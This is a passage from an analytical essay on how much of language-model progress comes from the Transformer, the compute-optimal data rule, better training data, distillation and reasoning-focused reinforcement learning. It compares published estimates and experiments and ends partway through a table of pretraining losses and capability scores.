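In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the data term falls as D^(−0.28), where D is the number of tokens. Under the older rule, D grows only as C^0.27, so the data term falls as C^(−0.076). With the best split, the whole reducible loss falls faster, as C^(−0.154). At high compute, the shortage of data therefore accounts for most of the reducible loss under the older rule. With a = 0.076 and b = 0.154, the earlier derivation gives a gain that grows as C^0.51, or roughly as the square root of compute.

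At lower compute the relationship is less simple. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain at any scale by assuming that the Hoffmann curve is correct and calculating how much compute a developer wastes by following the older rule. It gives these values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from the newer rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^21 | 1.8× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^23 | 7.3× |
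| 10^24 | 18× |

At 10^16 FLOP, the older rule errs in the other direction, with too small a model and too much text. The two rules happen to match around 10^19 FLOP. Above that, the older rule falls further behind the newer one as compute grows.

The table shows how much compute developers would have wasted by following the older rule exactly. In practice, they probably wasted less, so the historical gain at the largest scales was smaller. For Gopher's budget, the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, which would have taken about 14 times as much compute as necessary. DeepMind made Gopher much smaller and trained it on more text. By the same loss formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the compute.

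### Adding up the gains in 2023

To estimate total progress, Gundlach and colleagues combined their fitted curves with the formula for data allocation and figures from other publications. They calculated the gains for a compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is the compute of a notable model in 2023 according to a trend from Epoch AI.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
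| LSTM to Transformer, with the older data rule | 352× | 72% |
| Older data rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and other refinements | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress. The other 12% comes from mixture of experts (roughly 2×) and refinements to the Transformer since 2017 (about 1.3×).

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The November 2025 version gave a total of 6,930× for 2023 and attributed 91% of a larger gain at 2025 compute levels to the same two changes. Some commentary still uses the older figures, and the abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML still gives 6,930×.

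The first two rows are not fully independent. The experiments compared LSTMs with Transformers that had plenty of data, and extending those curves to 2023 gives a combined gain of about 1,300×. Gundlach and colleagues then divided this by the 3.7× from the formula to get 352× for a Transformer with too little data. If developers' actual mistake reduced efficiency by less than 3.7×, the Transformer's share would be larger and the total would stay the same. If the newer rule's gain were 1.6×, the top of the range in the final version of the 2024 study, the Transformer would account for about 82% of the progress.

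The total also counts compute on the Transformer's side. It means that an LSTM would need about 3,360 times as much compute to match a 2023 model, or around 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Counted on the LSTM's side, the gain is much smaller. The published curves give the retro Transformer an advantage of only about 230× over an LSTM with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with about 1,400× when the Transformer has that budget. (The 1,400× differs from the 1,300× above because the published exponents are rounded.)

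### The remaining gap

The 2024 estimate of 22,000× is about 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360×. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations that they didn't test could account for the difference. Their total corresponds to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023.

The 2× value for mixture of experts could be too low. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20× at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* suggests why other studies find less. Mixture-of-experts models need more text for each parameter they use, so comparisons that give them the same ratio of text to parameters as standard models put them at a disadvantage. The commenter reads one careful comparison as showing a gain of 3× when the model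 uses an eighth of its experts and 6× when it uses a thirty-second. Replacing the 2× value with 7× would raise the total gain to almost 12,000×, and even more of it would depend on scale.

The Transformer's estimated advantage also depends on the compute level chosen. The 2023 level in the calculation follows a trend among notable models rather than the largest runs. Gopher, from 2021, used 44 times as much compute, and at that scale the LSTM curve would put the Transformer's advantage about 3.5 times higher.

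So a missing factor of 6.5 is easy to explain, and its size is weak evidence of how many small innovations the calculation left out. The two totals also measure different things, because the 2024 study assumed that each year of progress saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, while the 3,360× applies at only one scale.

The scale-dependent account explains how the 2024 study could find steady progress without a steady supply of inventions. Between 2017 and 2023, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 17-fold, from about 77× to about 1,300×, as long as developers gave it enough data. This growth came from larger training runs, but a statistical fit that represents progress only by publication date would attribute it to better methods. This may also be why the 2024 study estimated the Transformer's advantage at less than 10×.

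### The reference algorithm decides the growth rate

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary series of modern Transformers that all use mixture of experts. The design never changes, but each year's model uses 4.2 times as much compute as the last, in line with the historical trend. The gain grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

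Both measurements are correct, but the first, which shows the LSTM falling further behind, is of little use for judging whether this year's methods are better than last year's. Measured progress against an old reference can therefore stay fast for years after researchers have stopped improving anything.

The opposite calculation holds compute fixed and lets the methods change. Using the older version of the paper, Forethought puts the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400× if compute grows as it did historically, and at 155× if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, which already gave a large gain at 10^18 FLOP.

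### How far can the curves stretch?

The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, but the total applies to 10^22 FLOP. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes this as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He thinks the results are considerable evidence for scale dependence, but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. He also notes that the pattern could itself change with scale, and says the experiments were small because compute was limited. The final ones took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017.

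The total is very sensitive to the exponents. In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. If they hold the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If they change only the exponent, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×. The narrower range is more informative because the wider one includes curves that contradict the losses the team measured. But the narrower range still includes 22,000×, so the experiments don't show that the 2024 estimate was too high.

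The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, much less than a 25% change in the difference between the exponents. The bigger risk is that the curve bends beyond the data, or that better settings would give the LSTM a steeper slope. The floor of 1.9 is a smaller concern, since varying it from 1.6 to 2.2 changed the total much less.

The slope measured in the LSTM experiment may change at larger scale, and the data rule is a reason to take that risk seriously. Kaplan and colleagues measured that rule's exponent on small models, with a good fit, but it turned out to be wrong for large ones. The models in the LSTM experiment are in the same size range. Judging by the vocabulary and widths in the paper, embeddings make up nearly all the parameters of the smallest Transformer and over 40% of those of the largest. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the earlier counting mistake by measuring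 the operations directly, but the slope may still change once the rest of the network dominates.

Some evidence supports the Transformer curve. Porian and colleagues used larger models and similar data and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, close to the 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The LSTM curve has no comparable check at large scale, because researchers stopped training large LSTMs once Transformers had taken over. The estimate of 3,360× therefore depends mostly on the LSTM curve, which is less well tested.

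The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the Transformer's advantage grew within or close to the range of the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues had also seen LSTMs fall behind on longer passages years earlier. Within the narrower sensitivity range, the Transformer and the newer data rule still account for most of the progress from the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues included. That share doesn't extend to everything that made models better, since they took rough figures for data from other publications and left out post-training.

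Ho gives another reason to doubt that scale dependence fully explains algorithmic progress. The estimate of 2.23× a year in the older version of the paper is well below his own estimate of 10×, and models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute. Larger runs can't explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

An innovation can also become less useful at larger scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers drop such ideas, so a list of innovations used in modern models will tend to favor those that hold up or improve with scale.

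### One invention or a bundle?

If the Transformer counts as one invention, that invention supplied 72% of the measured progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats it as one very large change whose advantage grows with scale, and attributes perhaps another 10× to improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018.

But the switch from an LSTM to the retro Transformer changed many things at once. It replaced recurrence with attention, stacked many layers, and added normalisation and shortcuts that carry information past each layer. Researchers had introduced most of these ideas before 2017, and the Transformer's designers combined them. If four ideas had contributed equally, each would have supplied 18% of the progress, about as much as the newer data rule. Gundlach and colleagues tested no designs between the LSTM and the retro Transformer, so their experiments can't show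 how much each idea contributed.

Evidence from the other direction comes from *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which studies the xLSTM, a modern recurrent network built much like a Transformer. Both designs alternate between a layer that combines information from different tokens and a layer that processes each token separately. To combine information, a Transformer uses attention, while an xLSTM uses an updated LSTM memory that can process a passage in parallel during training.

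Beck and colleagues trained 672 xLSTM and Transformer models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using the same recipe for both. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude, up to nearly 10^23 FLOP. The xLSTM is a recurrent network, like the classic LSTM, but extrapolation suggests that a classic LSTM would be more than a thousand times less efficient than a Transformer at 10^22 FLOP.

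The xLSTM succeeds partly because the test uses long passages. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the passage length, and at 8,192 tokens it is a noticeable share of the total. The xLSTM's memory needs less compute, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. When Beck and colleagues compared the best models for each budget by size instead of compute, both designs fell close to the same line.

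The result makes it hard to attribute the Transformer's steeper slope to attention alone. Features that the two designs share, such as deep stacks of similar layers and parallel training, may matter as much. The result doesn't show that the LSTMs of 2017 would have scaled as well, because the xLSTM borrows from years of work on Transformers and its memory differs from the original LSTM's. It also doesn't show that the Transformer was unnecessary, since nobody had a recurrent network like this when developers began to scale up.

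Whether the Transformer was one large step or several therefore depends on whether one counts adoptions or ideas. Developers adopted it as a package within a few years, but it combined several ideas whose separate contributions are unknown. An experiment could turn an LSTM into a Transformer one part at a time and measure the slope of the scaling curve after each change. The results could show whether a single part made the curve steeper or whether it took the combination.

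## How much of the gain comes from better data?

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers kept the training text fixed, but developers changed their text a great deal over the same years. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit. By 2025, developers were filtering copies of much of the public web, paying specialists to write examples, and generating new text with other models.

Most estimates of algorithmic progress can't separate improvements to the data from improvements to the network or the training procedure. They compare compute with performance and credit better methods with any gain that compute doesn't explain. If a developer halves the compute needed for a given score, the estimate is the same whether the developer discarded useless pages from the training data or used a better optimizer.

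The 2024 study of published losses estimated separate rates for parameter efficiency and data efficiency, but the data efficiency rate doesn't measure dataset quality, because a better optimizer can also get more out of each token, and that would appear in the fit as data efficiency. Most of the progress in the study was in data efficiency, which Epoch AI considers only weak evidence that datasets improved.

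Loss can also greatly understate the benefit of better text. A dataset full of explanations and worked problems may raise exam scores without making a model much better at predicting Wikipedia articles. In one test, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained billion-parameter models for 96 passes over a billion tokens of low-, medium- or high-quality text. Better text improved the benchmark scores substantially, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest loss. Repeating text this many times is unusual and can make a model overconfident, which distorts the loss.

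The boundary between data and algorithms is partly a matter of definition. Software selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, so one could call the collection an algorithmic improvement. The practical solution is to attribute a gain to data if it appears when researchers change the text and keep the training recipe fixed.

### The case for data

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress in recent years was progress in data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same network and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Llama 2 may still be better at recalling obscure forum posts, which no benchmark tests. Millidge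 compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over generations.

This comparison isn't controlled, because training on more text also takes more compute. Millidge also points to what developers pay for data. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. That is good evidence that developers value such data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves. Developers also appear to spend much more on researchers and experiments.

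Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds the argument plausible for another reason. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at his estimate of 10× a year, efficiency should have improved about a million-fold. The two networks don't look different enough to explain that much improvement. Better data could explain the rest, but the yearly rate could also be lower than he estimates. At 3× a year, the total would be about 700×.

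Steven Byrnes supports a large role for data by estimating that the learning algorithm contributed little. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he puts the algorithm's gain since 2018 at no more than about 10×, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. He allows up to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for a handful of refinements such as rotary encoding, and 2× for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. These multiply to about 9×, or roughly 30% a year. Byrnes counts data separately, along with chip-specific engineering, methods that reduce the computation needed for long passages, and changes such as reasoning that he thinks don't translate well into efficiency.

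These are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the 10× might not cover properly. One of them is the optimizer Muon, which the commenter thinks is worth about 2× by itself.

Byrnes checks his view against Karpathy's 600-fold reduction in the cost of matching GPT-2. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, engineering 2.5×, the learning algorithm 5× and better data 8×. Nobody measured the 8×, and it looks high given that the FLOP needed fell about 21-fold. If the learning algorithm contributed 5× of that, only about 4× is left for data, though GPT-2's compute is uncertain enough that 8× is possible.

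It is hard to tell from published models' scores whether a gain came from better data or better methods, as another exchange under the essay shows. A commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag. The commenter thought DeepMind had better methods, although its paper described nothing that would obviously explain the gap. Byrnes replied that DeepMind's training data also had about 20 times as much text from books.

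### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Millidge suggested testing this more directly by training old and new recipes on old and new datasets with the same compute. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published such an experiment.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a public training recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and differed in optimizer, position encoding, normalisation and activation function. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a approximation of GPT-2's training text that contains about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators filtered a far larger part of the web with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

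Patel and Han used five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best model size at each. Every run used the same tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens. They tuned the peak learning rate for the recipes, but not every other setting. They measured performance with OLMES, which averages ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. To calculate a gain, they found the least compute the newer version needed to match the older version's score at a given budget.

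At 10^19 FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12.0× from 2019 to 2025 (1.51× a year), and better recipes raised it 3.7× (1.24× a year). Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more efficiency from data than from models, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. On a log scale, the gain from data is about 1.9 times the gain from recipes.

They also conclude that the gains from better recipes and better datasets are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and another for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores.

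If each doubling of compute raised every version's score by the same amount, effects that add up in the score would multiply when converted into compute, and the combined gain would be 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. But when Patel and Han changed both the recipe and the data, they measured a gain of only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the low ends of their error ranges for data and recipes multiply to 26×, which is more than the high end for the combined gain, about 20×.

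The 88% and the 15× are compatible. The 88% describes all 49 combinations, so it is weak evidence about the one that pairs the newest recipe with the newest data. Each combination was trained only once, so the other 12% includes both real interactions and noise. Also, if scores fall steeply at small budgets, a higher score at a fixed budget means only a little more compute saved.

Because the savings overlap, the share of the gain credited to each change depends on which one is counted first. The table is based on the assumption that Patel and Han measured the gain from each change with the other component kept at its 2019 version.

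| Order of changes | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× | 1.2× | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |

Averaged over the two orders, data accounts for about 72% of the gain. Data therefore contributed more in this experiment, but how much more is uncertain.

The result also depends on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a newer dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and program code, scored much lower on OLMES than those trained on OpenWebText. Such text may do little to help with everyday multiple-choice questions, and a programming benchmark could have ranked the datasets differently. GPT-NeoX, a later recipe than GPT-2's, scored lower at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on educational web text.

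### Would larger models show the same split?

Patel and Han warn that they may have overestimated the importance of data because they used small models. A small model can store only so much, so useless text harms its learning more than that of a large model, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn the useful parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a huge budget would have to repeat the best pages dozens of times, which can work less well than training on a larger and more varied collection. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that ever larger training runs may force developers to accept lower-quality text.

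The experiment probably also understates the value of changes to the model. Patel and Han think many such changes helped mainly by making larger runs possible, which matters little for runs of 10^19 FLOP with short passages. The comparison also left out improvements to the tokenizer and reductions in the cost of running a finished model.

Other omissions may make data look less important than it is. The experiment didn't test expert-written or synthetic text, and OpenWebText is too small for a large run. At 10^19 FLOP, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. At 10^21 FLOP, it would need about 58 billion, or more than six passes through the collection. A larger dataset would then have an advantage even if its pages were no better.

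Data quality still seems to matter in larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites three Nvidia runs, each of which trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Average scores on ten tasks were 53.2 with the FineWeb-Edu dataset, 57.0 with DCLM and 60.1 with one of Nvidia's own datasets. That 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the new network component the paper proposes. However, this comparison involves only one architectural change and doesn't convert the points into compute.

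In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) created the DCLM collection and made the most thorough comparison. They gathered 240 trillion tokens of web text and varied how they selected from it, while keeping the training recipe fixed at each of five scales. Their largest standard runs used 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget. They tested the models on 53 tasks, including a core set of 22 that give fairly stable results even for small models.

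The best way to choose pages was a simple classifier that looked at words and pairs of words and kept the 10% of pages that most resembled a set of good examples. The core score was 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. This fits Millidge's point that text similar to the tested tasks helps most. Leaked test questions don't seem to be the reason, since scores on MMLU and HellaSwag were slightly higher after suspected matches with them were removed.

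| Model and training text | Tokens | Core tasks | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DCLM | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| 7B, FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| 7B, DCLM | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.1 |
| 7B, DCLM with added code and mathematics | 2.6 trillion | 57.1 | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 57.6 | 66.2 | 46.3 |

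Li and colleagues emphasise that their model beat Llama 2 on MMLU with 7 times less compute, and came close to Llama 3 with 6.6 times less. These ratios are imperfect measures of data quality. Llama 2 was ahead on the average of all 53 tasks, and Meta's training recipes differed in other ways. Meta also trained these small models on far more text than makes the best use of compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The last several trillion tokens probably helped it relatively little, so a competitor can save a lot of compute by skipping them.

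The comparison with FineWeb-Edu is cleaner because Li and colleagues trained both models. The model trained on DCLM text did better on all three measures with half the compute, so the gain is more than 2×. FineWeb-Edu was already carefully filtered, so the gain over older, less filtered text should be larger.

Li and colleagues also tested whether small experiments can identify good datasets. They compared ten ways of selecting text and found a correlation of 0.84 between the scores of models with about 400 million parameters and those of 7-billion-parameter models. When the smaller models had 3 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.98. The ranking also stayed similar with a different Transformer design and with Mamba, a network that doesn't use attention. This stability makes it less likely that Patel and Han's data gains would vanish in larger models, though the compute saving could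 still change.

In these experiments, better data and better training settings reinforced each other. With a low learning rate, filtering raised the MMLU score from 25.4 to 29.2. With a better learning rate, it raised the score from 25.5 to 38.3. Part of this difference comes from the test, because guessing gives 25% and a weak model can improve without scoring above that level. But filtering also helped more on the core tasks, adding 4.4 points with the better learning rate and 2.7 with the low one. So the interaction between data and recipe can go in either direction, and the percentage of the gain attributed to data in a comparison of two recipes may not hold for another pair.

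### The teacher that nobody counts

A developer can also improve the training text with another model, either by having that model write it or by distillation, in which a smaller student learns to match the larger teacher's predictions. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a count of compute that includes the teacher. With the approximation of 6 operations per parameter and token for training and 2 for prediction, it becomes

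C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S and T stand for student and teacher. The first term covers training the student, the second covers the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the third covers training the teacher. Studies of algorithmic progress usually count only the first term.

In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a student model with 66 million parameters to imitate BERT, a Google model with 110 million. The student scored 77.0 on a set of language tests, compared with BERT's 79.5. Training took about 90 hours on eight V100 chips. The student was trained on the same text as BERT, so better source text can't explain the saving.

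The student learned from the probabilities that BERT gave to many possible words, which carry more information than the correct word alone. It also started with copies of half of BERT's trained layers. When Sanh and colleagues started the student from random values instead, its score fell by 3.7 points, more than when they removed any single part of the training objective.

According to Epoch AI's figure, DistilBERT took about 3 units of compute for every 100 that BERT took. A developer who had to train both would use 103 units and end up with a slightly worse model than BERT. Distillation saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. If the compute for training the teacher were split across ten students, each would take 13 units, for a gain of about 8× instead of 33×. Running the teacher matters less here because, by the formula, it adds a little over half the compute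 used to train the student.

Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger set of experiments, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. When the compute budget had to cover training both the teacher and a single student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss. When a teacher already existed, distillation was more efficient up to an amount of compute that grew with the size of the student, after which ordinary training caught up. A better teacher didn't always help, because a student can fail to learn from a teacher that is too much more capable than it is.

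Synthetic text moves compute onto another model in the same way, but it can also help a model learn facts that repetition alone doesn't teach it to use. *Physics of Language Models* found that a model that saw a fact in the same words up to 100 times often still couldn't answer questions about it, but could when the training text varied the wording.

How much efficiency distillation appears to add depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The apparent saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 72%.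 Ho guesses, on weak evidence, that distillation saves several-fold across a broad range of tasks.

Distillation can keep raising measured progress long after its invention. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that it should give a single jump, because small models afterwards improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that as teachers improve, a student of fixed size improves too, and matches performance that used to require a larger model. He thinks this is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about 3× a year. Part of the teachers' improvement comes from larger training runs, so growth in compute at the leading companies can show up as better efficiency in everyone else's small models.

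Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the measured progress. The main estimate from benchmark scores, 6× a year, excludes models the team knew were distilled. But researchers can exclude only the cases they know about, and model outputs also reach training data in less visible ways. Li and colleagues used no web pages from 2023 or later, partly to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. Developers who include newer pages are training partly on text from earlier models, and no estimate of their training compute includes the compute used by those models.

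## How much has training after pretraining added?

Better text improves a model during pretraining, but since late 2024 some of the largest gains have come afterwards, from reinforcement learning that trains a model to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were the first of these reasoning models.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning has a model write text and rewards it for the results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up for mathematics. The model attempts each problem 16 times, each attempt earns a reward, and the average of the 16 rewards is subtracted from each one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training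 then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, each gets 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 was the model that could use step-by-step reasoning productively, which led the company to train for it directly. The essay describes post-training as eliciting capabilities that pretraining has already created. Raschka (2026) takes a similar view in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

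Pretraining loss captures none of this, partly because developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning starts. It also tests next-token prediction, which gives the model no room for working. To predict the text "17 × 24 = 408", a model has to produce 408 immediately. On an exam, a reasoning model can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them, which helps a great deal.

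### Pricing a technique in compute

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure such improvements in terms of training compute. They relied entirely on published results, such as the comparison of Toolformer with GPT-3. In another comparison, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, prompted to reason step by step, beat the 540-billion-parameter version on some tests. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 9 times as much compute. On those tests, step-by-step prompting therefore helped at least as much as a 9-fold increase in training compute.

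"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) reviews techniques applied after pretraining. Most of them improved performance on some benchmark by as much as a more than 5× increase in training compute would have, and several by as much as a more than 20× increase. The training they required usually took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, but some techniques needed much more compute to produce each answer.

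| Technique | Tested on | Gain | Extra training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Several reasoning tests | over 9× | none | about 10× |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | over 26× | 0.05% | 200× |
| An agent that tests and revises its own code | Programming | over 10× | none | about 80× |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | A range of tests | about 10× | 2.5% | unchanged |
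| InstructGPT: training on human examples and preferences | Following instructions | over 3,900× | 0.31% | unchanged |

These numbers are less precise than they look. They are lower bounds that depend on which model sizes existed. Step-by-step prompting was worth "over 9×" in a comparison of PaLM's two larger versions and "over 67×" in a comparison of the smallest and the largest. The choice of task matters even more. InstructGPT's training was worth thousands of times more compute for following instructions but nothing on many older language tests. Researchers also tend to test a technique where they expect it to work. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models.

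Compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated for some techniques, because they let a model do things that no amount of extra training would. For example, a bare language model can't operate laboratory equipment however long its developer trains it, but some agents can.

### From GPT-4o to o1

Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the idea to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark score for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Then they found the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the pretraining compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built on.

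For example, suppose a base model scores 50% and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. Ten times the compute would raise the score to 80%, and a hundred times would raise it to 94%. If reasoning training raises the score to 80%, it is equivalent to 10 times the compute. If it raises the score to 97%, it is equivalent to about 320 times the compute. Near the top of a benchmark, the three points between 94% and 97% more than triple the estimate.

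On GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was worth about 9×. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with two sets of competition math problems and other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. They think reasoning training added less than 20% to training compute.

They suggest that this gain may be larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. It is about the same as the 9.6× estimated for the Transformer in the 2024 study of published losses, and far below the 352× that Gundlach and colleagues calculated at 2023 compute levels. But those estimates are based on loss, so a technique that doesn't affect loss can't be ranked on the same scale.

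Improvements in OpenAI's pretraining methods over the years make the estimated gain too small, as in the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. The estimate could instead be too large if the reasoning models had better base models than Ho and Berg assumed. They consider the pairing of o3 with GPT-4o especially speculative, since OpenAI may have built o3 on the later GPT-4.1.

### Paying at use

A reasoning model scores better partly because it writes more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally on a log scale, so a total gain of 10× would be roughly 3.2× from each. The gain from training also requires more computation when the model is used, because even without extended thinking Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5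 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20.

Altogether, the newer reasoning model could write 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. A developer could instead have trained a conventional model with ten times the compute. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, that model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token would take 3.2 times as much compute, but its answers would stay short. If both models reached the same score, the reasoning model would need roughly 6 to 19 times as much compute per answer as the conventional one.

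Reasoning training therefore saves a lot of compute when a developer wants to reach a capability once, but little or none when millions of people use that capability every day. In practice, users can turn thinking down for easy questions, and there may not be enough good text for the larger pretraining run.

### Where reasoning helped little

Epoch AI had scores for both a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart on a set of benchmarks. The reasoning model did essentially no better on about 10% of them, and scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. The benchmarks with weak gains included GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little benefit from o1-preview for personal writing and editing.

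The obvious explanation is that a program can check a mathematics answer but not a short story, though this doesn't fit every case. The reasoning models o1 and even the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, an open-ended test of creative answers. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the 10% probably understates the share of ordinary work that gained little.

Even when results are easy to check, reinforcement learning may not bring fast progress. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, asks why models have improved more slowly at using a computer than at programming, although it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in identical copies of the software, but Amazon would block them if they all tried the same checkout. Developers therefore have to build replicas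 of websites and applications, which takes a lot of labor. Patel also mentions a shortage of good visual training data, so the limits of reinforcement learning can't explain all of the slower progress.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

Ho and Berg had to guess which base model lay behind each reasoning model. Newer data make the comparison cleaner. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set the pretraining losses of OpenAI and Anthropic models against their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家 report these values:

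| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
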